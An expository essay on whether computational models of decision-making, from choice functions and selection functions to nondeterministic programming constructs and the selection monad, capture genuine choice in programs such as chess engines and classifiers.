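# Do computational models of decision-making capture genuine choice in artificial agents?

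## What is being asked when we ask whether a program chooses

A computational model of decision-making is a formal description of how a system gets from several available actions to one. Economists write such models of shoppers and firms, and computer scientists build them into game players, route planners and robots. People who use these programs routinely say that a chess program chose to give up its queen, or that a route planner chose the ring road. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether such statements are literally true.

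The disagreement goes back to the early years of artificial intelligence. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) treated it as an engineering problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. People often decide what to do by evaluating the results of their possible actions. An intelligent program would have to do the same, they wrote, and show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine", one whose present state and rules fix what it does next.

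### One move, three programs

A program playing a board game has two legal moves, A and B. A scores 7, B scores 3, and the program plays A. The two moves are its options, meaning the actions that a model treats as available to an agent making a decision. Three programs could all behave this way and work very differently inside.

One of them searches. McCarthy (2000) describes how the usual chess program does this. It lists the available moves, tries each one to get a score, and plays the move with the highest score (or the first one that is good enough for its purpose). To score A, the program works out the position A would lead to, the opponent's possible replies, and its own answers to those. At some depth it stops and applies a formula to the positions it has reached. The resulting score of 7 sums up how well A turns out if both sides play sensibly from there. The same procedure gives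 3 for B. The program compares the two scores and plays A.

Another program has a lookup table, a stored list that gives an action for each situation. Its programmer ran the searching program once on every position the game can reach and wrote down the move it made. During a game, the table program finds the current position in the list and reads off "A" without comparing anything. The 7 and the 3 are no longer anywhere in the machine, and the list need not record that B was legal. Such a table is feasible for small games, but not for the whole of chess. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, points out that tic-tac-toe has few enough positions for one, and that Ken Thompson had built programs that used lookup to play chess endings with five or fewer pieces.

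The last version is a trained neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers used to turn an input into an output. Its engineers showed it positions together with the searching program's moves, and adjusted the numbers until the network gave the same move in every position. In play, the network takes in the position as a string of numbers, multiplies and adds, and produces one number for each legal move, with the larger one attached to A. The engineers wrote no instruction to try a move or to consider a reply. They also cannot simply read off what the numbers between input and output stand for. The philosopher Christian List (2025) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an architecture of this kind does not come with its own symbolic interpretation. The moves alone do not show whether training produced something inside the network that amounts to looking ahead or a very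 compact substitute for the table.

McCarthy observes that in humans, too, training and practice often replace the comparison of consequences with an automatic reaction. After a few hundred games, a chess player who once worked out why a certain recapture is right will make it without working it out again.

Real game programs often combine search with a network, but the two are separate in this example. We also assume that the three programs play the same move in every position and take the same time over it. An opponent who sees only the moves could not tell which program was playing. So anyone who thinks that one of the three chooses and another does not has to find the difference in how the program works or how it came to be.

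### Three questions in one

"Does the program choose?" conflates three questions: whether a formal model represents the decision correctly, whether a system that fits the model makes a choice, and, if it does not, what is missing.

The obvious model of the example has the options {A, B}, the scores u(A) = 7 and u(B) = 3, and the rule "take the option with the highest u". It correctly predicts the behaviour of all three programs. It also correctly describes what happens inside the searching program, but not the table program, which holds no scores. Whether it describes the network is hard to say, because the network's output numbers may or may not measure how good the moves are. Much of social science needs little more from a model than correct predictions. In List's account, economists explain what consumers buy by assuming that consumers face several bundles of goods, compare them by their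 preferences and pick one, and he allows the comparing to be anything from slow deliberation to instinct. A modeller who takes this approach can call the model correct without examining the program's internals.

Even if the model is correct, in whichever sense one prefers, it doesn't follow that anything has made a choice, because a fit of this kind can be very easy to achieve. If we list all the paths a thrown stone might follow as its options, and give the highest score to the path it does follow, the stone obeys the rule perfectly. List discusses a more plausible case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a thermostat that can be described as "choosing" to switch on the heating because it "believes" the room is colder than it "desires". Most people wouldn't take these words literally, and would say that the thermostat makes no choice, however well the description works.

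A genuine choice is one that the system itself makes, under whichever account of choosing is being discussed. A simulated choice is a process that represents or imitates a choice without the system making one. The searching program gives a fairly clear example of simulated choice when it works through the opponent's replies, because it represents an opponent choosing before any opponent has chosen anything. People dispute whether the program's own selection of A is any different.

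Those who deny that a program's choice is genuine should say what a real chooser has that the program lacks, and the published answers have surprisingly little in common. List collects several from earlier work on free will in machines. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require internal states like those of humans. Other authors tie free will to unpredictability. Keith Farnsworth objects that present-day robots are not "Kantian wholes", things whose parts exist for and by means of the whole, as an organism's do. List himself requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. McCarthy's criterion is comparing the consequences of alternative actions, which a lookup table does not do.

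Which of these a critic has in mind makes a practical difference. If an engineer added a random-number generator to the table program so that it occasionally played B, the program would be less predictable but would still compare nothing. The searching program does compare consequences, yet anyone who can run a copy of it can predict its choices perfectly. A critic who says only that a program "doesn't really choose" hasn't specified what an engineer would have to add, or whether adding anything could help.

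### What determinism does and does not rule out

The commonest reason for the bare "no" is that the program is deterministic. In the loose definition that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if, given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go from then on. For a machine the idea can be exact. McCarthy and Hayes model the world as a set of connected automata, simple devices that change state at each tick of a clock. In simplified notation each one obeys

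a(t + 1) = F(a(t), s(t))

where a(t) is the device's state at time t, s(t) is the signal reaching it at that time, and F is a fixed function. Given the starting states and the inputs from outside, the equations leave nothing open. All three game programs are deterministic in this sense. So is the network, provided that its numbers stay put during play and that it always takes the move with the larger output instead of drawing one at random. None of this requires physics to be deterministic as well. A chip can carry out its instructions reliably in a world with plenty of chance in it, and McCarthy remarks that he has no need to take a position on whether determinism is true.

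According to the argument from determinism, the program could only have played A, given the position and the program's state, so it could not have played B and therefore never had a choice.

Philosophers call the different actions that an agent could take in a situation its alternative possibilities, and an account that uses the phrase has to define "could". In ordinary speech, the word has several senses. McCarthy says that in one sense he can climb onto the roof of his house and jump off, and in another sense he can't. Similarly, the program could have played B in the sense that the rules permitted it, and in the sense that it would have played B if B had scored 9, but not in the sense that its actual state allowed it. Which of these senses matters for choosing is a substantial question, and calling the program deterministic does not settle it.

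Philosophers have mostly debated this question in terms of free will. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists deny it. Incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, and therefore that the world is not deterministic, are called libertarians, a label unrelated to the political view. Other incompatibilists conclude that nobody has free will. Some compatibilists drop the requirement of alternative possibilities. As List recounts, Dennett did so in some of his writings, using the example of Martin Luther, who refused to take back his criticism of the Church and reportedly said that he could do no other. We still count the refusal as free and as his own. List instead holds that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List therefore keeps the requirement of alternative possibilities,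 and has to explain how a system running on deterministic algorithms could have any.

The argument "The program is deterministic, so it makes no choice" leaves out a premise, that no deterministic system chooses. This premise extends incompatibilism about free will to choice, and it needs a defence. Incompatibilism about free will is also not the usual view among philosophers. In the survey List cites, Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will. In October and November 2020, 7,685 philosophers were invited to take the survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. According to PhilPapers' results page, *Free will*, 1,758 people responded to that question, and about one in twenty were agnostic or undecided.

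Those percentages are limited evidence. "Accept or lean towards" is weaker than List's "described themselves as", fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers took part, and the question did not mention programs. Bourget and Chalmers also decline to claim that the majority view among philosophers is a guide to the truth. But the survey does show that the people who study the missing premise disagree about it, so nobody can treat it as common ground.

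Compatibilism removes one objection to saying that the program chooses, but it gives no reason to say so. A car engine is as deterministic as a chess program, and compatibilists do not credit engines with free will. The searching program, the table program and the network are also equally deterministic, so any difference between them that bears on choosing must be something other than determinism.

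### Choice, free will and responsibility

Many of the works that bear on whether programs choose have "free will" in their titles, a phrase with several meanings. A choice is an event in which an agent faces some options and takes one, whereas free will is a capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) describes it as a "particular sort of capacity of rational agents to choose a course of action", and adds that the dispute is over which sort. That leaves room for choices made without free will. An incompatibilist could hold that a deterministic robot picks between two corridors, and even picks well, but deny that it does so freely.

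Moral responsibility is a matter of whether an agent deserves praise or blame. Levy (2024) reports in *Free Will* that philosophers typically understand free will as the kind and degree of control that agents need over their actions to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for them. List instead treats free will as a descriptive notion that explains behaviour, and holds that responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will without that capacity. Saying that a game program has free will would therefore be a startling claim on the definition Levy reports, because it implies that the program could deserve blame for a careless move. The same claim has no such implication on List's definition.

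The computer scientists are closer to List here. McCarthy explicitly sets credit and blame aside. East Germany deprived its citizens of choices, though not of whatever freedom some people hope to find in quantum mechanics, and he wants to give robots choices in that sense. He also separates having choices from being conscious of having them, so a program could have choices without any inner sense of deciding.

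Blum and Blum (2022) use "free will" in two ways when discussing a robot in a deterministic world. As List quotes them, they define free will as "the ability to violate physics", which no such robot could have. But they define exercising free will as just picking one option when there are at least two, which they think any animal or machine with the right kind of brain can do. Taken literally, these definitions imply that the robot exercises free will without having it. The apparent contradiction disappears if we read the second definition as being about choice.

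McCarthy ascribes "a little free will" to a chess program because, he says, it considers alternatives. A critic who replies that nobody would punish a chess program for losing is right, but that point is about responsibility and doesn't contradict McCarthy's claim.

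## Choice as a mathematical function

The simplest formal model of choosing comes from economics. A choice function f takes a set of options S, often called a menu, and returns the option or options picked from it. The result, f(S), must be a subset of S, and it can't be empty unless S is. In the board game from the last section, f({A, B}) = {A}. If the two moves had tied on score, f could have returned both.

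A choice function f specifies a choice from every menu the agent might face, including those it never encounters. With three options, there are seven such menus (three with one option, three with two, and one with all three). Economists can then check whether the choices are consistent with one another.

One condition they use is what Amartya Sen called property α. If an agent picks an option from a large menu, it must also pick that option from any smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, where the menu S is part of the menu T:

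if x is in S and x is in f(T), then x is in f(S)

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives an example that violates property α. An agent chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies when he learns that crème caramel is also available. Under property α, if he chooses brownies from all three desserts, he must also choose them when the only options are brownies and pie. No ranking of the desserts produces both of his choices, because the first requires pie to rank above brownies and the second requires the reverse.

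According to *Grabbing The Forbidden Fruit* (2025), which cites Sen's work of 1971, a choice function that always returns exactly one option satisfies property α exactly when it always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu under some fixed ranking. With finitely many options, we can build the ranking by offering the agent all of them, recording its pick, removing that option, and repeating until none are left. The order of the picks is the ranking. For any menu S, let x be the member that ranks highest. When the agent picked x, every other member of S was still on offer, so x was chosen from a menu that contained all of S, and by property α it is also chosen from S. Conversely, a function that always picks the highest-ranked option satisfies α, because the best option on a menu is still the best after some of its rivals are removed.

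An agent who breaks property α still seems to be choosing. Sen himself argued against imposing such conditions on rational choice, and his examples include a modest person who never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, she takes the small one. When a large slice is added, she takes the medium one. She breaks α, but she is plainly choosing, and with some care. A defender of the condition can reply that we described her options badly, because taking the medium slice is greedy when it is the largest and polite when it isn't, so these are different options. This reply saves α in her case, but if an option's description can include the rest of the menu, no option appears on two menus and no behaviour can break the condition.

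Satisfying α shows just as little, because a table that stores one dessert for each of the seven menus can satisfy it without comparing anything. The property is a test of whether a set of picks fits a ranking.

### From menus to scores

A choice function takes only a menu as input, whereas the searching program's pick depends on what each move leads to. The computer scientists Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva work with a kind of function that takes this further information as input. In *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction* (2009), they use it to connect game theory with mathematical logic.

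Their notation takes a moment to learn. Let X be the set of options and R the set of possible results, such as scores. X → R then stands for all the functions that assign a result to every option. One of them is the scoring p from our board game, with p(A) = 7 and p(B) = 3. A selection function ε takes an entire scoring and returns one option, so its type (the kind of thing it takes and the kind of thing it returns) is

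ε : (X → R) → X

The results need not be single numbers. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traveller choosing a flight. If she cares only about cost, p gives the price of each flight. If she also minds changing planes, p gives both the price and the number of stops.

A companion function, which Escardó and Oliva call a quantifier, takes the same input but returns a result instead of an option:

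φ : (X → R) → R

A familiar example is the function that takes a scoring and returns the highest score. The corresponding selection function returns an option that achieves that score. Functions of the first type are called quantifiers, a name that comes from logic. When R contains only "true" and "false", "some" and "all" behave like functions of this type, because each takes a property and returns true or false depending on whether some, or all, members of X have it.

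The two functions belong together when, for every scoring p,

φ(p) = p(ε(p))

On the right-hand side, ε(p) is the option that the selection function returns, and p(ε(p)) is that option's score. So the equation requires the selected option to achieve the result that φ gives. Escardó and Oliva illustrate this with a logic puzzle about a pub. In any pub there is a person such that everybody is drinking if and only if that person is. That person can be anyone who isn't drinking or, if everybody is drinking, anyone at all. This rule for picking the person is a selection function for "all".

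Some quantifiers, such as the average, have no selection function, at least over a finite set of options. If three options score 3, 7 and 6, the average is 5⅓, and no option has that score. Similarly, an agent's goal can be out of reach. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) mentions an agent who counts receiving a million dollars as the good outcome when none of his available moves leads to it.

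Suppose three options have scores a = 3, b = 7 and c = 5. The maximiser returns b, and its quantifier returns 7, which is p(b). Another rule checks the options in the order a, c, b and returns the first that scores at least 4. If none does, it returns the last one checked, so that it is a function on every scoring. Here it rejects a and returns c without checking b, so the result is 5. Herbert Simon called this sort of behaviour satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

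Both rules have type (X → R) → X, so the type does not require maximising. A selection function also records how the choice depends on the scores, which a choice function leaves out. When the scores are fixed and only the menu varies, the satisficing rule returns c whenever c is available, b from the menu {a, b}, and a only when there is nothing else. These choices satisfy property α, and an economist who saw only them would conclude that the agent ranks c above b above a and always takes the best. Changing the scores shows that the rule does not maximise. If b rises from 7 to 100, the rule still returns c, and if a rises to 4, it switches to a, although a has the lowest score of the three.

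The modeller has to decide how to handle options that score equally. Hedges and his co-authors allow a selection function to return several options at once, in the paper on decisions and in its companion on games, *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015). Escardó and Oliva's version returns exactly one, so a maximiser needs a rule for choosing between tied options, such as taking the one that comes first on the list.

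Hedges and colleagues argue for using selection functions in economics mainly because they can describe how people decide without first treating them as maximisers. For example, a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine will choose the 20-dollar bottle when the options cost 20 and 30 dollars. If the restaurant adds one at 40, she switches to the one at 30, which breaks property α. An economist can still invent preferences that this behaviour maximises, but Hedges and colleagues write that "while equivalent in outcome, the causal model of behaviour is different".

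Another of their cases is a judge who only wants to have voted for the winner of a contest, which is decided by majority among three judges choosing between two contestants. Given the other two votes, the function p maps her vote to the winner, and she looks for a vote x with p(x) = x. If both of the others back the first contestant, she must too. If they split, her vote decides the winner, so either vote works. A utility function could also describe her, with a value of 1 when her vote matches the winner and 0 when it doesn't. But to assign those values, the modeller has to work out who wins under each of her votes, which leaves the judge only to prefer 1 to 0. With a selection function, the modelled judge does that work herself. This is an advantage of the richer model for anyone who thinks that choosing consists in doing such work, but describing a judge with a fixed-point condition doesn't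 show that she actually computes a fixed point.

### Two moves in a row

So far each agent has made one decision with known results. In a game, the result of my move depends on your reply. Escardó and Oliva show how to build the decision for the whole game from the selection functions for its separate moves.

Suppose our program moves first, with A or B, and its opponent then has two replies. The numbers are the program's scores at the end:

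| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 3 |

Let ε be the program's selection function, which maximises the score, and δ the opponent's, which minimises it. Write p(x, y) for the score when the program plays x and the opponent replies y. The combined selection function, written ε ⊗ δ, has two steps:

r(x) = what δ returns when each reply y has the score p(x, y)

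m = what ε returns when each move x has the score p(x, r(x))

The output is the pair (m, r(m)), a move and the reply to it. In the example, δ compares 7 with 9 after A and returns reply 1. After B, it compares 10 with 3 and returns reply 2. With those replies, A scores 7 and B scores 3, so ε returns A, and the predicted play is A followed by reply 1. The program does not choose B for the possible 10, because it could get 10 only if the opponent chose the reply that was better for the program.

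Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. It solves the last decision for every position in which it could arise, then uses the answers to solve the one before. Repeating the combination handles longer games. Escardó and Oliva prove that when several players each move once and maximise their own payoff, the resulting play is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing their own move alone. The parts are also easy to swap. If we replace the opponent with a partner who maximises the same score, δ returns reply 2 after A, for a score of 9, and reply 1 after B, for a score of 10. The program's ε, which is unchanged, now returns B.

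The same operation also has uses outside games. Escardó and Oliva use it to find values that make a logical formula true and to find the shortest path through a network, although they concede that it is slower than the standard algorithm for finding paths. It also belongs to a structure called the selection monad, on which computer scientists have based programming languages with a built-in instruction to choose. This breadth is useful to mathematicians, but it gives philosophers a reason for caution, because a function in a proof about formulas can be called "the opponent's selection function" even though there is no opponent.

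### The type of agency

Selection functions also appeared in agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents mathematically. In 2018 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed *(A → B) → A* as a "type of agency" in a post of the same name on the forum LessWrong. Here A is a set of actions and B is a set of consequences. A commenter who found Escardó and Oliva's paper noticed that, except for the letters, this is the type of a selection function.

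Garrabrant reads the arrows as causes first and as functions second. On the causal reading, the fact that an action leads to a certain consequence causes the action. This is a natural way to describe doing something on purpose, as when someone opens a window because it will cool the room. His examples are the maximiser and, more loosely, gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how small changes to the network's numbers would change its error, then uses the result to adjust those numbers. Garrabrant warned that the post was a rant and would be sloppy, so it is better read as a suggestion than as a definition he would defend in detail.

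Defining choice as a function that takes the consequences of each action and returns an action is too broad. Commenters pointed out that a constant function, which returns the same action whatever the consequences, also fits this definition. Another comment shows by counting that any such function must ignore some differences in consequences. With three actions and ten possible scores for each, there are 1,000 scorings but only three possible outputs, so many scorings must lead to the same action. An agent differs from a constant function in which differences it ignores, and the definition does not specify which ones those should be.

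The comments also distinguish the consequences a program predicts from the actual ones. So far we have used p for both. If the opponent in our game blunders and answers A with reply 2, the program gets 9, but its selection function used the predicted 7. So Garrabrant's causal reading can hold of a real machine only indirectly, because the link between action and consequence must cause the action through the machine's representation of that link, whether or not that representation is correct.

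In a later post, from December 2022, the author tried to spell out the version whose input is the real world, but gave up on it and kept one that starts from beliefs and uses two selection functions. The first selects a forecast of what each action would lead to, given a score for how well the candidate forecasts match observation. The second selects an action, given that forecast. This describes an agent clearly better than the bare type does, because it includes a way to be wrong and correct the error.

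A series that began in November 2023 instead widened the model. Its author keeps the type but allows several acceptable options at once and drops the assumption that agents maximise. The wider model includes satisficers, as well as a rule that always returns the same option, which the author calls a rock and treats as a degenerate agent. Results can be states of the world instead of numbers. Classical game theory assumes that an agent has a utility function, whereas here that has to be established. A commenter objected that most of the new behaviours already belong to maximisers of some suitably chosen utility function. That is often true, but it doesn't settle much because, as the wine drinker example shows, the choice between the two descriptions doesn't depend on which bottle the drinker gets.

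### Information in, action out

A LessWrong post of 2026, *Explaining Volition Without Resorting to Free Will*, cuts the model down further. Its author thinks that "free will" explains choice about as well as "energy" explains why a bicycle moves. What actually happens when we choose, on this view, is that we gather information about which action is best and then perform it. Seen mechanically, this is a function from information to actions, and a chooser is anything that follows one. A computer that decides which tasks to run on which of its processors is a chooser. (The post calls this a "choice function", which is not the economists' use of the term.)

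This definition drops the scoring used by a selection function, which needs a result for each option. A chooser needs only information of any kind and an action that depends on it.

The author's test case is a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. For each image, it produces ten numbers, one for each digit, and its "choice" is the digit with the highest number. This last step is the maximiser from our worked example, with ten options instead of three. But each number measures how well a digit fits the image, not what would happen if the network gave that answer. If we attached the network to a machine that sorts letters by postcode, each answer would send a letter to a different town, but the ten numbers would stay the same. The classifier chooses by the post's definition, as the author accepts, but it doesn't if choosing requires comparing what different actions lead to, because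 it compares only how well the digits fit.

The definition may not exclude much. A thrown stone also responds to what happens to it, and the author doesn't explain what makes an input information or an output an action. In the comments, the author does say that the concept is useful because many things act better by using the information they have. If we treat this as a requirement, it rules out the stone and the constant function, but not thermostats and lookup tables, which act on what they detect and do it well. All three of our game programs then count as choosers, so there is no puzzle about which of them really chooses.

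The position is consistent, but it wins the argument only by definition. Someone who denies that the lookup-table program chooses already agrees that it turns positions into good moves. The disagreement is over whether choice requires something more, and a definition that leaves out every candidate for that extra ingredient gives the critic no reason to stop requiring it. The author's best reply is that nobody has said clearly what the ingredient is. When a commenter proposed that a real chooser could have output something else, the author answered that a different chooser in its place would have done so, which only moves the dispute to the meaning of "could".

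Another commenter raised a harder case, a controller that tunes itself until it can balance an inverted pendulum, a pole standing on its end. Engineers call the device a PID controller, after the three terms in its formula (proportional, integral and derivative):

push = K₁ × (error now) + K₂ × (error added up over time) + K₃ × (rate at which the error is changing)

The error is how far the pole leans from upright, and tuning means adjusting K₁, K₂ and K₃ until the pole stays up. The commenter asked whether the author was comfortable attributing volition to such a system. The author said that it does choose which direction to push.

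Unlike the classifier, the controller has no list of candidates, so it never compares a push to the left with a push to the right. It multiplies, adds, and moves the motor by the result. As with the thrown stone, one can invent a score that the actual push maximises, but nothing in the device corresponds to it. If the device tunes itself by trying several settings and keeping the one under which the pole wobbles least, it does compare alternatives, though these are settings rather than pushes. The definition doesn't distinguish this tuning from the controller's ordinary operation, since both turn information into action.

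The commenter's question was about another claim in the post, that we own our choices because we modify the functions that produce them. In reply, the author treats ownership as a matter of degree. A controller that tunes itself owns its pushes more than one tuned by a person, but less than a person owns her actions, because she can also change how she learns, while the controller can't change how it tunes itself.

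### One function, three programs

All these models describe choosing as a mathematical function, and two functions are the same if they return the same output for every input. Our three game programs therefore compute the same function from positions to moves, however they work internally. A definition of choosing based only on this function must count all three as choosers or none.

Selection functions have the same problem, even though they take scores as input and the table program holds no scores. An engineer could change the formula that the searching program uses to rate positions so that B came out at 9, and the program would then play B, while the same change would leave the table as it is. This is a real difference between the machines, but we find it by examining what their parts do, without using the mathematics. Once we know that a program computes scores and acts on them, a selection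 function describes that step very well. But we can also write down the same selection function for the table, as a description of the program from which somebody copied the moves.

The models also start from a set of options, X, that someone has already drawn up. This causes no trouble in a board game, because the rules list the legal moves. The case of a route planner is less clear. Its options are the roads on its map, so it can't return "take the train" or "stay at home", though the driver can do either. The classifier's engineers fixed its ten options when they built it, so it will return one of the ten even for a picture of a cat. We also don't believe that the paths we listed as the thrown stone's options were ever open to it. We can't express this in the models, because they don't explain what makes an action available to the thing that acts.

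## Choice as an instruction in a programming language

In a program, at least, an available option is a piece of code that the machine would run if it took the branch containing that code. Usually the programmer also writes a test that determines which branch the machine takes. But some languages let her state that one of several branches will run without specifying how the machine selects it.

### From a fixed branch to an open one

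The ordinary branching instruction is the conditional expression, which most programmers know as "if … then … else". McCarthy (1963), in *Functions Computable in Terms of Given Base Functions*, part of a longer paper on the mathematics of computation, writes it as a list of conditions p, each with its own expression e:

(p₁ → e₁, p₂ → e₂, …, pₙ → eₙ)

These arrows only link a condition to an expression, and are unrelated to the arrow in X → R. The value of the whole is the e that belongs to the first true p. In McCarthy's example,

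(4 < 3 → 7, 2 > 3 → 8, 2 < 3 → 9, 4 < 5 → 7) = 9

The last condition is true as well, but it comes too late in the list to matter.

A machine working through such a list never has to evaluate the expressions it skips. McCarthy relies on this when he defines the factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The definition returns 1 if n = 0 and otherwise n × (n − 1)!. For n = 0, the second expression would require the factorial of −1, a computation that never ends, but the machine stops at the first condition. A conditional can therefore select a branch without first computing the result of any branch.

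McCarthy's 1963 paper also contains an operator that leaves the outcome open, "amb", short for "ambiguous". An article on CodeProject, a site for programmers, recounts his explanation that ambiguous functions aren't really functions, because each input comes with a list of possible values. The possible values of amb(x, y) are x and y if both are defined, and otherwise whichever one is. His example is a function less(n), which can return any non-negative whole number below n:

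less(n) = amb(n − 1, less(n − 1))

The possible values of less(3) are therefore 2 and anything that less(2) can return, which is 1 or 0.

Each use of amb creates a choice point, a place in a program that allows several continuations without fixing which one the machine takes. The final result may still be fixed. Suppose a program starts with 3 and keeps replacing its number n with less(n) until it reaches 0. It might go through 3, 1, 0 or 3, 2, 1, 0, but it always ends at 0. We can prove this without knowing how the machine gets a value from amb.

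### For the program or against it

The result usually depends on what happens at the choice point. For example, a program that sets x to 0 or 1 and then divides 10 by x returns 10 if x is 1 and fails if x is 0.

Computer scientists call a choice angelic if the program succeeds whenever some way of choosing would let it succeed. Under this reading, the program returns 10. They call the choice demonic if the program must succeed whichever way the choice is made, as though an opponent were picking. Under this reading, the program is faulty because one of its branches fails. With erratic choice, the machine may take either branch, so the program works on some runs and fails on others.

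A machine can make an angelic choice by trying both values of x, so it doesn't need to foresee the division that comes after x is set. *Nondeterminism*, a set of university course notes, describes a small language in which "amb" splits the evaluation into two branches, "fail" ends the branch it occurs in, and "collect" gathers the values of the surviving branches into a list. If we treat division by zero as a failure, the branch with x = 0 disappears and the list contains only 10, although the machine did not pick x = 1 in advance. If we divide by x + 1 instead, both branches survive and the list contains 10 and 5, so the machine has not picked either value of x.

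McCarthy's amb helps the program only in a narrower sense. It avoids an argument that has no value, but its choice doesn't depend on what the program does with the value afterwards. Since 0 and 1 are both values, it may return 0 and make the division fail. One way to build it is to compute x and y in parallel and take whichever finishes first. This protects the program from a computation that never ends, and requires no judgement about which value is better.

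### The process and its environment

Tony Hoare's theory of communicating processes adds a distinction between choices made inside a machine and choices made outside it. In one of his examples, a machine gives change for a 5p coin, either as three 1p coins and a 2p or as one 1p and two 2p. If the customer decides which combination to take, Hoare calls the machine deterministic, because its environment settles what happens. If the machine settles the combination itself, and the customer can neither control nor predict it, he calls the machine nondeterministic.

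He writes P □ Q for a process whose environment can choose between P and Q, and P ⊓ Q for one whose environment can't. The environment chooses through the first action it takes part in. If P and Q both allow that action, the action doesn't determine which of them runs, and the choice becomes internal.

Hoare attributes internal choice to details we deliberately leave out of the description, such as how many coins of each size someone loaded into the machine, rather than to a decision by the machine. A fuller description of the same machine could be deterministic. An engineer can also meet the specification P ⊓ Q by building only P, in which case the only choice is the engineer's.

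Hoare's algebra does not even record when an internal choice occurs. One of its laws is

x → (P ⊓ Q) = (x → P) ⊓ (x → Q)

where x → P means "do x, then behave like P". A machine that takes the coin and then settles on a combination equals one that had settled on it before the coin went in. The algebra does distinguish a machine that settles the matter afresh for each customer from one that does so once and for all, because only the former can give two customers different combinations. So "internal" tells us that the environment does not determine the outcome. It gives no reason to think that the machine weighs anything.

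### Choices with rewards

Neither amb nor ⊓ comes with a reason to prefer one branch to another. Later languages add one by letting the programmer attach rewards or penalties to what the program does. *Smart Choices and the Selection Monad* (Abadi and Plotkin, 2023) mentions several, including DTGolog, a planning language, and SmartChoices, a system that uses machine learning to make the choices in otherwise ordinary programs.

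The SmartChoices paper uses binary search, a method of finding a number in a sorted list, as an example. The program looks at one position in the list. If the number there is too small, it continues to the right, and if it is too large, to the left. Textbook versions always look in the middle. In the SmartChoices version, the programmer only tells the program to choose some position m between the two ends, and gives it a penalty of 1 each time the search has to continue.

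The middle of a sorted list is often not the best place to look for a number. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 50, 100, the number 50 is about halfway between the ends in value, but it is eighth of nine in position. A learning system that records the number it is looking for and the values at both ends, and gets feedback on how much work the search took, can learn to look further right in lists like this one without the programmer writing a rule for it.

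A perfect chooser would look in the eighth position straight away and incur no penalty. Abadi and Plotkin call such a solution unrealistic. The chooser would already have to know where the number is, which is what the program is meant to find. Defining the best choice is therefore different from having a way to make it, and their own language begins with the definition.

### Eight instead of six

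Abadi and Plotkin take a small functional language, in which programs are built by applying functions to values, and add two constructs. "M or N" is a choice between running M and running N. "c · M" earns a reward of c and then runs M. Their tiny example is

(5 · true) or (6 · false)

which returns "false" with a reward of 6, because 6 is more than 5.

The result of a larger program is defined by first unfolding the program into a tree of choices and rewards, using the language's ordinary rules, and then treating the tree as a game for one player. A strategy is a list of the choices the player makes, and its reward is the sum of the rewards earned along the way. The program's result is the result of the strategy with the highest total.

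Suppose the left branch pays 5 and then offers 0 or 1, while the right branch pays 2 and then offers 0 or 6. If we use the letters a to d for the four possible results, the program is

(5 · ((0 · a) or (1 · b))) or (2 · ((0 · c) or (6 · d)))

and the player has four strategies:

| First turn | Second turn | Total reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 5 + 0 = 5 | a |
| left | right | 5 + 1 = 6 | b |
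| right | left | 2 + 0 = 2 | c |
| right | right | 2 + 6 = 8 | d |

A greedy rule, which always takes the larger immediate reward, goes left for 5, then takes 1, for a total of 6. The optimising semantics (a mathematical account of what each program does) returns d with a reward of 8. Its first move yields 3 less than the greedy rule's but makes 5 more available on the second turn.

The definition compares complete strategies, but Abadi and Plotkin prove that we can get the same answer one choice at a time, as in backward induction, except that the same player moves twice. The best second choice adds 1 on the left and 6 on the right, so the left branch is worth 6 and the right branch is worth 8.

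If two strategies have the same total, the program selects the one the programmer happened to type further to the left. So "(0 · true) or (0 · false)" returns "true", and swapping the two sides would make it return "false".

A second language adds branches that depend on chance. The optimiser can't control these, so it maximises the average reward. Suppose a fair coin decides the second turn on either side in our example. The left branch is then worth 5.5 on average and the right branch 5, so the program goes left. The rewards are the same as before, but the 6 counts for less because the program can't choose it.

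### How a part of a program takes account of the rest

The best choice in one part of a program may depend on what comes after it. Consider

(1 · true) or (0 · false)

On its own, this program returns "true" and earns a reward of 1. But suppose it is part of a larger program that then gives a reward of 3 if the answer is "false" and nothing if it is "true". The best answer is now "false", for a total of 3 instead of 1. We therefore can't describe what the small program does by naming a single result.

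Abadi and Plotkin describe it by a function. The function takes the rewards that the rest of the program would pay for each result, and returns a result together with the reward earned on the way to it. Its type is

(X → R) → R × X

where R × X stands for a pair, a reward and a result. Without the added R, this is the type of a selection function. In our example, the function returns (1, true) if the rest of the program pays nothing either way. It returns (0, false) if the rest pays 3 for "false", leaving the 3 itself for the later part to add.

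The selection monad consists of functions of this kind and a rule for joining them. In programming, a monad is roughly a type of computation with a standard way to run one such computation after another. The rule joins an earlier part of a program to a later one much as ε ⊗ δ joined two moves in a game. The score of each option in the earlier part depends on what the later part would pick after it. A part that contains no choice returns its value whatever the scores are.

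We now have two accounts of the same program. One searches through all the strategies for the whole program, and the other builds up the answer from functions for the parts. The adequacy theorem is that the two agree. Nothing runs after a complete program to add more reward, so we give its function a score of 0 for every result. The function then returns the best strategy's total reward and result. In our example, both accounts give a reward of 8 and the result d.

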